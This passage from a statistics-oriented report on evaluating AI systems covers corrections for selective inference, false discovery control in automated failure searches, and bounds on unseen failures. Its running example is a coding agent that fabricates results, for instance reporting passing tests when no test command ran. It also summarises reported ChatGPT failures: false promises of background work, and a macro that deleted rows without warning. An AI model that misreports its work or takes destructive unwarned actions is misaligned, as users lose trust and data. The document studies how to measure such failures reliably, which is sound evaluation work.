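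The method requires a bounded error measure and independent cases that come from one population and were not used to train the algorithm. The collection of groups must have a finite VC dimension, which limits how flexibly it can divide the data. Any finite list of groups meets this condition, as does the set of all intervals on a line. The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In simulations, bounds that should have held 90% of the time held in 81% to 87% of trials with 200 cases and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. The coding team's situation is closer to the 200-case simulations, because its 1,000 transcripts come from only 200 scenarios.

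The team could use this method if a fixed program recorded simple facts about each transcript, such as whether a test command ran and whether the final message reported passing tests. With 30 such yes-or-no features, and each category defined by one or two of them, there are 465 possible categories. One of them is "reports passing tests, but no test command ran", and the team could choose it after reading everything. Cherian and Candès bound error rates within groups, so their method applies most directly to questions such as whether the agent fabricates more often on tasks with slow tests. Resampling and keeping the largest change would work the same way for the rates of the 465 categories.

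If a fixed judge model applies categories written in ordinary prose, each definition picks out a set of transcripts, so the number of possible categories is finite. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ sequences of 50 words. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent values between 0 and 1, would need a margin of about 48 percentage points to cover all of them with 1,000 transcripts. To get a useful bound, the team has to restrict what can count as a category before it starts reading.

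### Conditioning on the choice

A Bonferroni interval is reliable on average over all the batches a team might have collected, but Neufeld and colleagues argue that this is the wrong standard for a selected result. In their simulation with one truly superior candidate, 90% Bonferroni intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate ranked first. They prefer intervals that contain the true value in 90% of the batches that lead to the same choice, though they accept that others may reasonably want only the average guarantee.

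Conditional selective inference provides such intervals. It accounts for the fact that fabrication could rank first only if its measured rate exceeded the runner-up's. For each possible true rate, the calculation takes the usual bell curve of measured rates and keeps only the part above the runner-up's measured rate. It then rescales that part to a total probability of 1. The interval contains every true rate for which a measured rate of 6% would not be unusually high or low on this truncated curve.

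The table applies the formulas to a measured rate of 6%. All the intervals assume that transcripts are independent. The conditional intervals also assume that the category rates vary independently and have the same standard error.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| No correction | 4.5% to 7.5% |
| Even split, with 6% in the confirmation half | 3.9% to 8.1% |
| Bonferroni for 20 categories | 3.7% to 8.3% |
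| Bonferroni for 1,000 categories | 3.0% to 9.0% |
| Conditional, runner-up at 2.5% | 4.5% to 7.5% |
| Conditional, runner-up at 5.5% | 1.7% to 7.4% |

The conditional interval is practically the same as the uncorrected one when the runner-up is far behind, because fabrication would have ranked first in almost any batch. If the runner-up is close, luck could easily have decided the ranking, and the lower limit drops sharply. It would be below zero if the runner-up had appeared in 59 transcripts instead of 55. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that intervals of this kind have infinite expected width. Adding a little random noise before picking the winner, and conditioning on that noisy choice, avoids this problem but requires deriving a new formula for each selection method.

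Clusters are harder to correct for than winners. Biologists often group cells by their gene activity and then use the same measurements to test which genes differ between the groups. Evaluators do something similar when they convert transcripts to lists of numbers, group them with an algorithm, and test how the groups differ. Clustering finds groups even in uniform data, and the groups then differ on whatever the algorithm used to separate them. In Neufeld and colleagues' simulations with no real clusters, ordinary 90% intervals for the difference between two clusters the algorithm found contained the true value only 37% of the time.

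Splitting the data doesn't solve this, because assigning a held-out cell to a cluster requires the same measurements that the researcher wants to test. The coding team's split avoids the problem as long as the team only counts how often a category occurs. The problem would return if the team tested whether transcripts labelled as fabrication contain more claims of success, because such claims are part of the definition of fabrication.

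Neufeld and colleagues tried a conditional method for clusters on blood cells of two known types. The uncorrected analysis found that 800 of 1,000 genes differed at the 1% level, and the conditional method found 686. But the method assumes normally distributed data, works only with certain clustering algorithms, and could not be combined with the preprocessing used in the other analyses. Its results were also surprisingly sensitive to the random seed used for clustering.

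All these calculations need a selection rule that somebody can write down, such as "report the highest of 20 rates" or a clustering algorithm. "Read the transcripts and name what looks wrong" doesn't qualify, because nobody can say which other batches would have led the same readers to the same categories. Neufeld and colleagues consider the method unlikely to suit unrecorded, ad hoc exploration. Applying the winner's formula to the coding team's 20 rates would correct for the ranking but not for how the categories arose.

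Having a language model read the outputs and define the categories doesn't supply the missing rule. A fixed prompt and random seed make its choices repeatable, but correcting the interval would still require knowing which other batches would produce the same categories. No one can derive that from the model's internal workings. Estimating it by simulation would take many alternative batches, which can't be generated once the agent is retired, and the model would rarely write the same 20 definitions for two different batches.

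The team may do better by having new readers, human or model, split the old transcripts and define the failure categories from scratch. The split is genuine if nobody gives the new readers the original codebook and the team publishes the result whatever it is.

### Adding noise instead of splitting

Data thinning divides each measurement into two independent parts instead of dividing the cases into two sets. For a measured rate Y with a known standard error σ, the analyst draws a random number ζ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ε(1 − ε)σ². The first part is εY + ζ and the second is the rest of Y. If Y is normally distributed, the two parts are independent, so the analyst can choose the winner from the first and estimate its rate from the second. ε sets the share of the information used for choosing. When ε is one half, the final interval is 1.41 times as wide as an ordinary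 one, the same as after splitting the cases evenly.

A count of independent yes-or-no labels can be thinned, although a single label cannot. For the coding team, this means randomly splitting the 1,000 labelled transcripts into two groups, finding the most frequent category in one group and reporting its rate in the other. Even though the team has read every transcript, this removes the winner's curse from the choice among the 20 categories, provided that the team chooses by a mechanical rule and splits the transcripts only once. It doesn't remove the bias from defining the categories around these transcripts. Thinning the transcripts themselves would require a known probability distribution for text, which nobody has.

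An evaluator might instead use data thinning, which splits the numbers representing each transcript into two parts, then cluster the transcripts on the first part and compare the clusters on the second. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, show why this tends to fail when the data contain real clusters. The noise used to split the numbers has to match the variance within each cluster, but the analyst doesn't know the clusters yet and can calculate only the overall variance, which also includes the distance between clusters.

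Suppose two equally large clusters have means of −2 and 2 and each have a variance of 1. The overall variance is 5. If the analyst adds noise with that variance to each value to make the first part and subtracts the same noise to make the second, the parts have a correlation of −0.67 within each cluster instead of zero. When the algorithm wrongly splits one real cluster in two, the accidental difference in the first part carries over to the second, where a test is likely to find it significant. Hivert and colleagues confirmed in simulations that this raises the false-positive rate. Thinning with the overall variance also made real differences harder to detect, even when the algorithm had found the correct clusters. The analyst can't choose the right noise without already knowing the clusters that the analysis is supposed to discover.

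The problem was milder in the blood-cell data. In cells of a single type, where few real differences should exist, thinning gave more trustworthy results than the uncorrected analysis but still produced too many small p-values. Neufeld and colleagues think this is probably because the data did not follow the assumed distribution.

### Methods for selected model scores

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider developers who try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score. Their method, SIREN, starts once the developers have fixed a shortlist of prompts. It repeatedly divides a separate pool of questions in two, uses one half to weight the prompts by their scores, and measures the weighted average score on the other half. To compute a confidence interval, it randomly reweights the questions many times, which accounts for each question's effect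 on both the prompt weights and the measured scores.

The researchers tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets, a total of 176 combinations. The best prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points too high relative to a reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error relative to the same value was between −0.20 and +0.08 points.

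Most of that advantage comes from the choice of reference, as expected from SIREN's weighting rule. In the main experiments, the rule gives better prompts barely more weight. Two prompts with accuracies of 35% and 30% get weights of about 51% and 49%, so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist, and the best prompt's score will exceed it. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh questions, the average absolute errors were 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Each method also correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. The experiment is a good reminder to define the estimand, but it doesn't show that SIREN estimates the chosen prompt's performance more accurately.

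SIREN can't help the coding team either, because it needs questions that the search did not use. It would suit a team that took its categories from an earlier evaluation and had one unread batch for both choosing a headline category and estimating its rate.

*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies a case where reusing the selection data is safe. A developer picks the best of several models on a panel of test items, trains an update of the winner, and tests whether the update is better. The winner's score on the panel is probably inflated, so an update tested on the same items will tend to look worse than it is. Reuse therefore makes it harder to approve a bad update. It also requires fewer new answers, because the developer already has the winner's. With 256 new answers, the developer can make 256 comparisons on the old panel but only 128 on new items, where both models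 have to answer.

The audit counts the items that the update fixes (b) and those that it breaks (c), and ignores the rest. If the update made no difference, each changed item would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, so the p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. With 15 fixes and 5 breaks, the p-value is 0.021, which is below the 0.05 threshold, so the audit approves the update. Chen and Li prove that the chance of approving an update that is no better stays at or below 5%, whichever model was selected and however the models' mistakes are correlated. The proof requires that the items be independent and that the developer settle how it would update each candidate before seeing the panel results.

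Chen and Li tested the audit on 112 updates, half trained in a way meant to help and half in ways likely to cause harm. They compared it with an audit that had the same budget but used new items.

| Task | Audit | Helpful updates approved | Harmful updates approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bank customers' requests | Reused panel | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| | New items | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
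| Inflecting words | Reused panel | 26 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| | New items | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

The one supposedly harmful update that passed had improved accuracy on separate test items by 1.86 points. The average accuracy of the resulting models differed by about 0.2 points between the audits, in opposite directions on the two tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that reuse leads to better decisions. In a retrospective analysis of 112 earlier updates, all beneficial, 99 passed with the reused panel and 86 with new items. This suggests that reuse helps when the improvement is real but the budget is too small to detect it reliably.

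A safety team with a retired model's transcripts could run a newer agent on the same scenarios, but an inflated failure rate for the old model would make the new agent seem to have improved even if it hadn't. Chen and Li's argument would support only the opposite conclusion, that the new agent shows the failure more often, and only if the list of categories existed before the old transcripts did.

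## Controlling false findings in automated searches for failures

A few people reading 1,000 transcripts might name 20 failure categories, while a language model can read the same transcripts in minutes and propose hundreds of patterns. It might propose, for example, that a coding agent fabricates results more often when the tests are slow. Some of these patterns will look convincing by chance. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a hypothetical automated research system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. If none is true, about 100 will still pass a test at the 5% level. If 100 are true and the test detects them all, about 95 false ones will also pass, so nearly half of the findings will be wrong.

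The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V/max(R, 1), where R is the number of reported findings and V is the number of those that are false. A Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding, which becomes very strict with hundreds of candidates. Controlling the FDR at 10% allows some false findings, but on average no more than a tenth of those reported. In Sargsyan's simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, testing each at 5% gave an FDR of 41%, while a method called LORD kept it near 1%. In LORD, each test uses up a little of the permitted error, and each discovery restores some.

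The false discovery rate (FDR) applies to patterns, not to individual failures. One correctly read transcript is enough to prove that an agent invented test results in a particular run. The claim that the agent invents results more often when the tests are slow is a prediction about new runs, and it can be false even if every transcript cited for it is genuine. If the agent invents results in 6% of runs regardless of test speed, 1,000 transcripts will contain about 60 real cases, and a model searching those cases will probably find some trait that many of them share.

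Grouping failures automatically can still produce false findings. *ProbeLLM* (2026) sorts the failures found by its search into clusters and treats the number of clusters as a sign of how varied a model's failures are. Models with higher error rates tended to have more clusters (a correlation of 0.864), which *ProbeLLM* presents as evidence that the count is meaningful. But a model that fails more often gives the clustering algorithm more failures to divide, so the correlation could arise even if the clusters had no predictive value.

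### How many proposed patterns are false

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind have measured how often such proposals fail. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* defines behaviour discovery as a search in which an algorithm may send a target model at most B queries and must return a list of hypotheses that it classifies as established. Each hypothesis has a null version that a test could reject, such as "when asked to summarise a famous novel, the model writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time".

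They set five tasks, with budgets of 400 to 900 queries:

- **Word count:** for which dishes does a model write longer recipes in French than in English?
- **Hedging:** on which topics does a model avoid hedging words?
- **Cats:** which prompts make an image model favour a particular coat colour?
- **Handedness:** which prompts make it draw mostly right-handed people?
- **Symmetry:** which patterns can it mirror correctly across a vertical line?

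Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each searched for word-count patterns in Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash also searched for hedging patterns in GPT-4o-mini. For the image tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash investigated Gemini 3.1 Flash Image.

The team tried five existing search methods that use no statistical test. The simplest prompts the target model to describe its own behaviour. Two others spread queries over a fixed list of topics, and a fourth generates new edge cases from earlier answers. The most elaborate, the investigator agent, logs all queries and answers and uses the log to plan the next round.

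Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so Madras and colleagues tested each reported pattern on 100 new queries. If a pattern is false, its p-value on new data is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of false patterns have a p-value above 0.5. Doubling the number of patterns above 0.5 estimates how many are false.

By this estimate, the uncorrected methods had false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95%. Across all seven combinations of task and models, the published figures average 38% for the investigator agent and 82% for self-description. The rates also varied with the model doing the search. On the recipe task, the edge-case method's rate was 83% with Gemini and 8% with Claude.

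When asked about itself, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 predicted that dense patterns or dark backgrounds would reduce its accuracy on the symmetry task to below 90%, but it passed 99 of 100 new trials. The investigator agent proposed that the same model would fall below 90% on Chinese characters, but it passed 95 of 100. New trials did support a pattern about vertically stacked symbols, with only 70 passes in 100.

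The estimates are too high when the real effect runs in the opposite direction, because p-values then bunch near 1 and the doubling counts too many patterns as false. For self-description on the hedging task, the estimated FDR was 100% even though about a fifth of the patterns passed the new test. The estimates may be too low because the model that proposed a pattern also wrote the queries for checking it. A pattern that holds only for prompts in that model's style would pass.

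### E-values and the e-BH rule

Evaluators need a rule for deciding which patterns to report, even when many patterns depend on the same runs. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses p-values, does not guarantee its target false discovery rate under every kind of overlap. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduced e-BH, a version that guarantees the target rate however the patterns overlap.

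An e-value measures evidence for a pattern. It is never negative and averages at most 1 if the pattern is false. It resembles the return on a $1 bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. A return of $50 is strong evidence, because a bet against a true null would return $50 or more at most one time in 50. The formula E = κp^(κ−1) converts a p-value to an e-value, for any κ between 0 and 1 fixed beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes 0.5/0.01 = 50. E-values from successive batches of new queries can be multiplied, so three batches that each have a p-value of 0.01 give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

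To apply e-BH to K hypotheses with a target FDR of α, evaluators sort the e-values from largest to smallest. They then find the largest k for which

k × (kth largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α

and accept the top k hypotheses. With 20 hypotheses and a 10% target, the left side must reach 10.

- If one e-value is 50 and the rest are close to 1, the calculation for k = 1 gives 1 × 50/20 = 2.5. No larger k reaches 10 either, so the rule accepts nothing.
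- If five e-values are 50, the calculation for k = 5 gives 5 × 50/20 = 12.5, and the rule accepts all five.

Four would also have been just enough, since 4 × 50/20 = 10. A pattern accepted alone needs an e-value of 200, but if ten are accepted together, each needs only 20. The threshold is lower for a longer list because one false finding makes up a smaller share of it.

If the rule accepts k patterns, each has an e-value of at least K/(αk). Each false pattern on the list adds 1/k to the false share, and 1/k is at most α/K times that pattern's e-value. There are at most K false patterns, each with an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α. Expected values add in the same way whether or not the patterns are related, so the bound holds even when patterns overlap.

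This protection requires stronger evidence. Benjamini–Hochberg would accept a single pattern out of 20 with a p-value of 0.005, while e-BH would require a p-value of about 0.000006 after conversion with κ = 0.5. Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that e-BH is typically no more powerful than Benjamini–Hochberg when the e-values come only from converted p-values. They also describe a "boosted" version that multiplies the e-values when more is known about their distribution.

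A 10% FDR is an average across lists, so any one list can be less than 90% correct. If the five e-values of 50 belong to five wordings of one pattern, all tested on the same runs, the five findings will be true or false together. A method whose lists are entirely wrong one time in ten and entirely right otherwise has an FDR of exactly 10%.

### Testing the proposals on new queries

Madras and colleagues first used e-BH as a wrapper around the five existing methods. The search uses half of the query budget and can inspect the answers without restriction. The other half is used for new queries that test each proposed pattern, which keeps discovery separate from confirmation. The wrapper converts the resulting p-values to e-values and applies boosted e-BH with a target false discovery rate of 10%.

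This brought the average FDR to 2% or less on the text tasks and to between 7% and 19% on the image tasks. The highest single FDR was 29%, for self-description on the handedness task. Madras and colleagues suggest that some hypotheses in these runs were worded too loosely to test properly, a problem that no statistical correction can fix.

The wrapper also reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36% for the same number of queries, partly because the search could use only half of them. This figure may slightly overstate the loss. A pattern counted as true if it reached p ≤ 0.05 on new queries, which up to one false pattern in 20 will do by chance, and the uncorrected lists contained far more false patterns.

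### DISCO

A search can also lose discoveries because e-BH needs K in advance. With 900 queries in batches of 30, a search could test up to 30 patterns. If it tests only ten, using K = 30 makes the required e-values three times as high as they would be with K = 10. Evaluators can't substitute the actual number afterwards, because a search might stop proposing new patterns once an early one looked promising. The total would then be small in just those runs where a false pattern had looked promising by chance, and the small total would make that pattern easier to accept.

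DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, limits what the search can learn from its results so that the actual number becomes safe to use. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. A language model chooses an earlier pattern to test further or proposes a new one. The statistical test for each pattern is fixed before its first query.
2. A separate model call writes a batch of queries, and the target model answers them.
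3. The test gives a p-value, which DISCO converts to an e-value and multiplies into the pattern's running total.
4. DISCO stops testing a pattern once its total reaches a ceiling (50 in the experiments) or it has had a maximum number of batches (three).

At the end, DISCO applies e-BH using the number of patterns it actually tested.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions. DISCO must stop testing patterns at limits set in advance. The model that chooses what to test may receive only a rough grade of the evidence for each pattern, such as weak or moderate, and none of the target's answers. The distribution of p-values for false patterns must be known. Each answer must depend only on its own query, which holds for an unchanging model with no memory between conversations but could fail for an agent that keeps notes.

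Under these assumptions, the FDR is at most αA + K̄H. Here α is the target FDR, A is the largest average running total of a false pattern that stays below the ceiling, K̄ is the maximum number of patterns, and H is the chance that a false pattern reaches the ceiling. In one example with α = 5% and K̄ = 30, A is about 1 and H is 0.00006, so the bound is 0.05 + 0.0018, or about 5.2%. With a ceiling of 50 and more aggressive betting, H rises to 0.0026 and the bound to about 12%. DISCO can compensate by running e-BH at a stricter level.

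The experiments used a version of the guarantee calculated after each run. It keeps the FDR at or below 10% if no false pattern reached the ceiling, and the probability that none did was about 97%. Counting the other 3% as complete failures would raise the overall limit to about 13%.

The table shows the average number of true patterns per run and the estimated FDR. For methods that have a target, the target is 10%.

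| Method | True patterns, text | FDR, text | True patterns, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, uncorrected | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Batch-by-batch testing, K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Accept any running total above 10 | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods that guarantee control of the false discovery rate. Some of its runs used a variant that let the search see the exact evidence and the target's answers, and used a different calculation to preserve the guarantee. Hiding that information did not worsen the results overall. On the text tasks, DISCO found 8.9 true patterns per run with the information hidden and 5.3 with it visible.

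The rule in the last row accepts any pattern whose running total passes 10. This limits the chance of accepting each false pattern to 10% but doesn't control the FDR. Over all seven combinations, the rule found as many true patterns as DISCO on average (7.0) and equally few false ones, probably because many of the patterns the models proposed were true. In a simulation where true patterns were scarce, the rule exceeded the target FDR while DISCO stayed within it. If only five of 100 proposed patterns are true, a 10% error rate could let through nine or ten false ones, about two-thirds of the resulting list. Searches for rare safety failures are more likely to resemble the simulation.

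Of the five tasks, the symmetry task was the closest to a search for failures. DISCO found only about one true pattern per run on that task, while the uncorrected investigator agent found 2.3 among its 7.5 proposals. A team that can check every proposal by hand may prefer the uncorrected agent's longer list.

None of this protects against a judge that makes the same mistake every time. If the coding team's judge wrongly flags long transcripts, the claim "the agent fabricates results on long tasks" will still appear to be confirmed, however many new queries the team tests.

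### Searching results that already exist

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces JANUS, a method for teams that have only a fixed set of results to search. JANUS starts with a list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions and compares the error rates of questions with and without each one. It also shuffles each property's labels among the questions to create decoys, which can be linked to the errors only by chance. It uses the decoys to choose a threshold at which the expected number of chance findings is at most 10% of the number of real properties that pass. A property must also show a difference in error rate of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on held-out questions.

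The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions designed to be harder when they required more lookups. The error rate was 65% for questions with a long chain of lookups and 7.5% for the rest. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five involved long chains and probably reflected one underlying weakness. On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, an existing search tool found groups with high error rates, while JANUS confirmed no patterns among the properties tested.

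Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% target and the same held-out check gave the same results as JANUS, but was less likely to confirm false patterns. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that every pattern was false, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials on the larger list of properties, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the JANUS rate by more than half.

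Finding nothing on the public benchmarks is weak evidence that no patterns exist. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS confirmed a true difference of ten percentage points less than 4% of the time. A difference had to be at least 36 points to be detected in 80% of trials. Safety failure rates are often too low to differ by that much. If the coding agent fabricates results in 4% of 500 short tasks and 8% of 500 long ones, the p-value is about 0.008 even if all runs are independent. That would be significant if this were the only pattern tested, but not if 20 were tested and none of the others looked promising.

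### Choosing the error level afterwards

If an evaluator finds nothing at the 10% level and then tries 15%, the guarantee of ordinary methods no longer holds, because it assumes that the level was fixed before anyone saw the data. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) develops confidence intervals that allow the level to be changed after seeing the data. It gives the example of a researcher who calculates a 99% confidence interval for a vaccine's risk, finds it too wide to be useful, and tries 95% and then 90%.

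Confidence intervals built from e-values limit the expected penalty for missing the true value, even if the analyst picks the confidence level after seeing the data. An interval that misses incurs a penalty of 1/α, where α is one minus the confidence level, so the penalty is 10 for a 90% interval and 100 for a 99% one. A correct interval incurs none. In large samples, the expected penalty is at most 1. Chugg and colleagues prove that, for intervals that behave in the usual way, only e-values can achieve this. They also warn that this differs from the usual guarantee, because intervals that analysts chose to report at the 95% level may miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

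The intervals are also wider. In large samples, the simplest version extends ln(2/α)/λ + λ/2 standard errors on each side, where λ must be chosen in advance. The table shows this interval for 60 fabrications in 1,000 independent transcripts, with λ set to 2.72, which gives the narrowest 95% interval.

| Level | Ordinary interval | Post-hoc interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.8% to 7.2% | 4.2% to 7.8% |
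| 95% | 4.5% to 7.5% | 4.0% to 8.0% |
| 99% | 4.1% to 7.9% | 3.5% to 8.5% |

The same flexibility is available for lists of findings. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) credits Ramdas and Wang with proving that users of e-BH can choose the target afterwards, and extends the result to a broader family of methods. If three of 20 e-values are 50, e-BH accepts nothing at 10%, because 3 × 50/20 is 7.5, below the required 10. It accepts all three at 13.3%, and the team may report them at that level. The procedure still controls the average ratio of the false share to the chosen level. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (2025) points out that with methods designed for a fixed level, this average can grow without limit if users pick the level to suit the data. The e-values must not depend on the level, so a team can't reuse e-values boosted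 for a 10% target after switching to 13.3%.

Post-hoc methods let the evaluator choose the significance level after seeing the data, but they don't correct for choosing the question from the same data. If the coding team studies fabrication because it ranked first in these transcripts, the post-hoc interval is still centred on an inflated 6%. An e-value calculated from the transcripts that suggested a pattern may average well above 1 even when the pattern is false. Sargsyan similarly argues that no FDR correction can make p-values valid if they come from data that a system has already used.

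### OpenAI's search through real conversations

OpenAI has searched for unknown failures on a much larger scale but has reported far less detail about its statistics. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to judge ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow this. The models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then decide whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain it. Other model calls then group the problems into themes. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models.

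Some of the cases are clear failures. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and deliver results later, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows without a warning or backup.

Sheahan also reports that problems with GPT-5 were more likely to involve tone than problems with GPT-4o were, but that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in following instructions, conversational flow and honesty. Sheahan describes how these patterns were tested only in a footnote, giving a significance threshold of p < 0.05 and reporting that every result "survived corrections for multiple comparisons".

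Sheahan does not name the correction, so readers can't tell whether it limited the chance of even one false finding or the share of findings that were false. The article also doesn't give the number of tests, the size of the differences, or the number of conversations behind each comparison. Sample size matters because the judges reviewed millions of conversations, and large samples can make very small differences statistically significant. With a million conversations for each model, a difference between failure rates of 1.00% and 1.03% would be significant.

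The article also does not state whether the comparisons used different conversations from those that produced the themes. If they used the same ones, a correction that counted only the final themes would be too weak. Differences between each model's users could also produce real but misleading contrasts.

As a check on the judges, Sheahan notes that the findings agree with public complaints about GPT-5's tone and with OpenAI's internal tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but it supports findings that people already suspected. To assess a previously unknown pattern, readers would need to know how many comparisons were made and how many times the pattern appeared in new conversations. OpenAI's later deployment simulation came closer to this by counting failures in new conversations.

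## Bounding the failures that no category covers

The coding team's 20 categories can't rule out other important failures, but the team can use its 1,000 transcripts to put an upper limit on how common an unseen failure could be. How to calculate that limit depends on whether the team has one particular failure in mind, a list of possible ones, or none.

### Failures that never appeared

Suppose that before reading any transcripts, the team worried that the agent might delete a customer's files, and then found no case in 1,000 independent transcripts. If deletion occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the bound is close to 3/n, or 0.3% here. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the formula to calculate how many trials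 without a failure are needed to put the bound below a given rate: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how to report a count of zero. It found no false alarms in a test of 20 components. Instead of claiming that the evaluator makes none, the paper gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate and states that this limit does not extend to classes of component outside the test.

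The 3/n bound holds only for a failure that the team named in advance. Suppose 20 independent failures each occur in just over 0.3% of runs. Each has about a 5% chance of being absent from 1,000 transcripts, so the chance that at least one is absent is about 64%. A team that looked for absent failures afterwards and reported that one of them occurs in at most 0.3% of runs would be wrong.

To cover M possible categories, the team can allow each an error probability of 0.05/M. The bound becomes ln(M/0.05)/n, which for 1,000 transcripts is 1.0% with 1,000 categories and 1.7% with a million. The team doesn't have to guess M if each transcript falls into at most one failure category. At most 1/p categories can then have a rate of p or more, because the rates can't add up to more than 100%. Substituting 1/p for M and setting the bound equal to p gives about 0.8% for the same 1,000 transcripts,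 however many rarer categories exist.

This bound applies to each kind of failure separately. It doesn't limit the total rate of unseen failures, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to release the agent.

### The chance of meeting something new

Knowing the number of undiscovered kinds of failure wouldn't answer that question either, because some occur far more often than others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure once in 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

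The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next transcript will show a kind of failure not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The estimate is s/n, where s is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of transcripts. If four kinds of failure each appear once in the coding team's 1,000 transcripts, the estimate is 0.4%.

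A kind of failure with rate p is absent from n transcripts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the chance of meeting something new. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two expressions are almost equal whatever p is, so the method works even if the team doesn't know the rates or the number of kinds. In the earlier example of 50 rare failures that each occur once in 5,000 runs, each expression comes to about 0.8% when summed over the 50 failures.

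*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends s/n as a conservative upper bound for deciding when to release software, but it is conservative only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common bugs, s/n was at least as large as the true value in 53% of samples of 25 reports and 89% of samples of 100. When the true value is small, the error in the Good–Turing estimate can also be large relative to it. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a proof that the ratio of the estimate to the true value need not converge to 1 as the sample grows, unless the rare categories follow a suitable pattern.

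The estimate is also invalid if readers name a category only after seeing a second example, because then no category has a count of one and the estimate is always zero. The team therefore has to record every failure that occurred once, including those it never turns into categories.

A team that split its transcripts can get a proper confidence bound on the rate of uncovered failures by reading the confirmation set after the main count. If two of 500 independent transcripts contain a failure that the frozen codebook doesn't cover, the estimate is 0.4% and the 95% upper bound is about 1.3%. A judge given only the codebook can't do this count, because it checks only for the categories listed there.

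### Repeated runs and unrepresentative scenarios

Correlation between runs of the same scenario weakens all three calculations. The table compares 1,000 independent transcripts with the extreme case in which all five runs of each scenario have the same outcome.

| Calculation | 1,000 independent transcripts | 200 scenarios, five identical runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, one absent category named in advance | 0.3% | 1.5% |
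| Upper bound, any absent category out of 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Good–Turing, four kinds seen once | 0.4% | 2.0%, if the team counts by scenario |

With the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, 1,000 transcripts are about as informative for estimating a failure rate as 333 independent ones. If no failures are found, using 333 as the sample size gives an approximate upper bound of 0.9% on the rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that this substitution is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from scenario to scenario. That model gives a bound of about 0.7%.

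Repeated runs can make the Good–Turing estimate too low, which is the more dangerous error. A failure confined to one scenario may appear in three or four of its five runs, so it no longer counts as seen once, and the estimate falls. If all five runs always matched, no kind of failure could appear exactly once and the estimate would be zero. The team should instead count the kinds found in only one scenario and divide by the 200 scenarios. Four such kinds give an estimated 2% chance that a new scenario will reveal a new kind of failure.

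These figures apply only to scenarios like the ones tested. Kaur points out that finding no failures on test prompts does not limit how often a model could fail in deployment without some assumption connecting the two. For example, a model could fail only on requests that customers often make but the test almost never includes.

### Deciding when to stop looking

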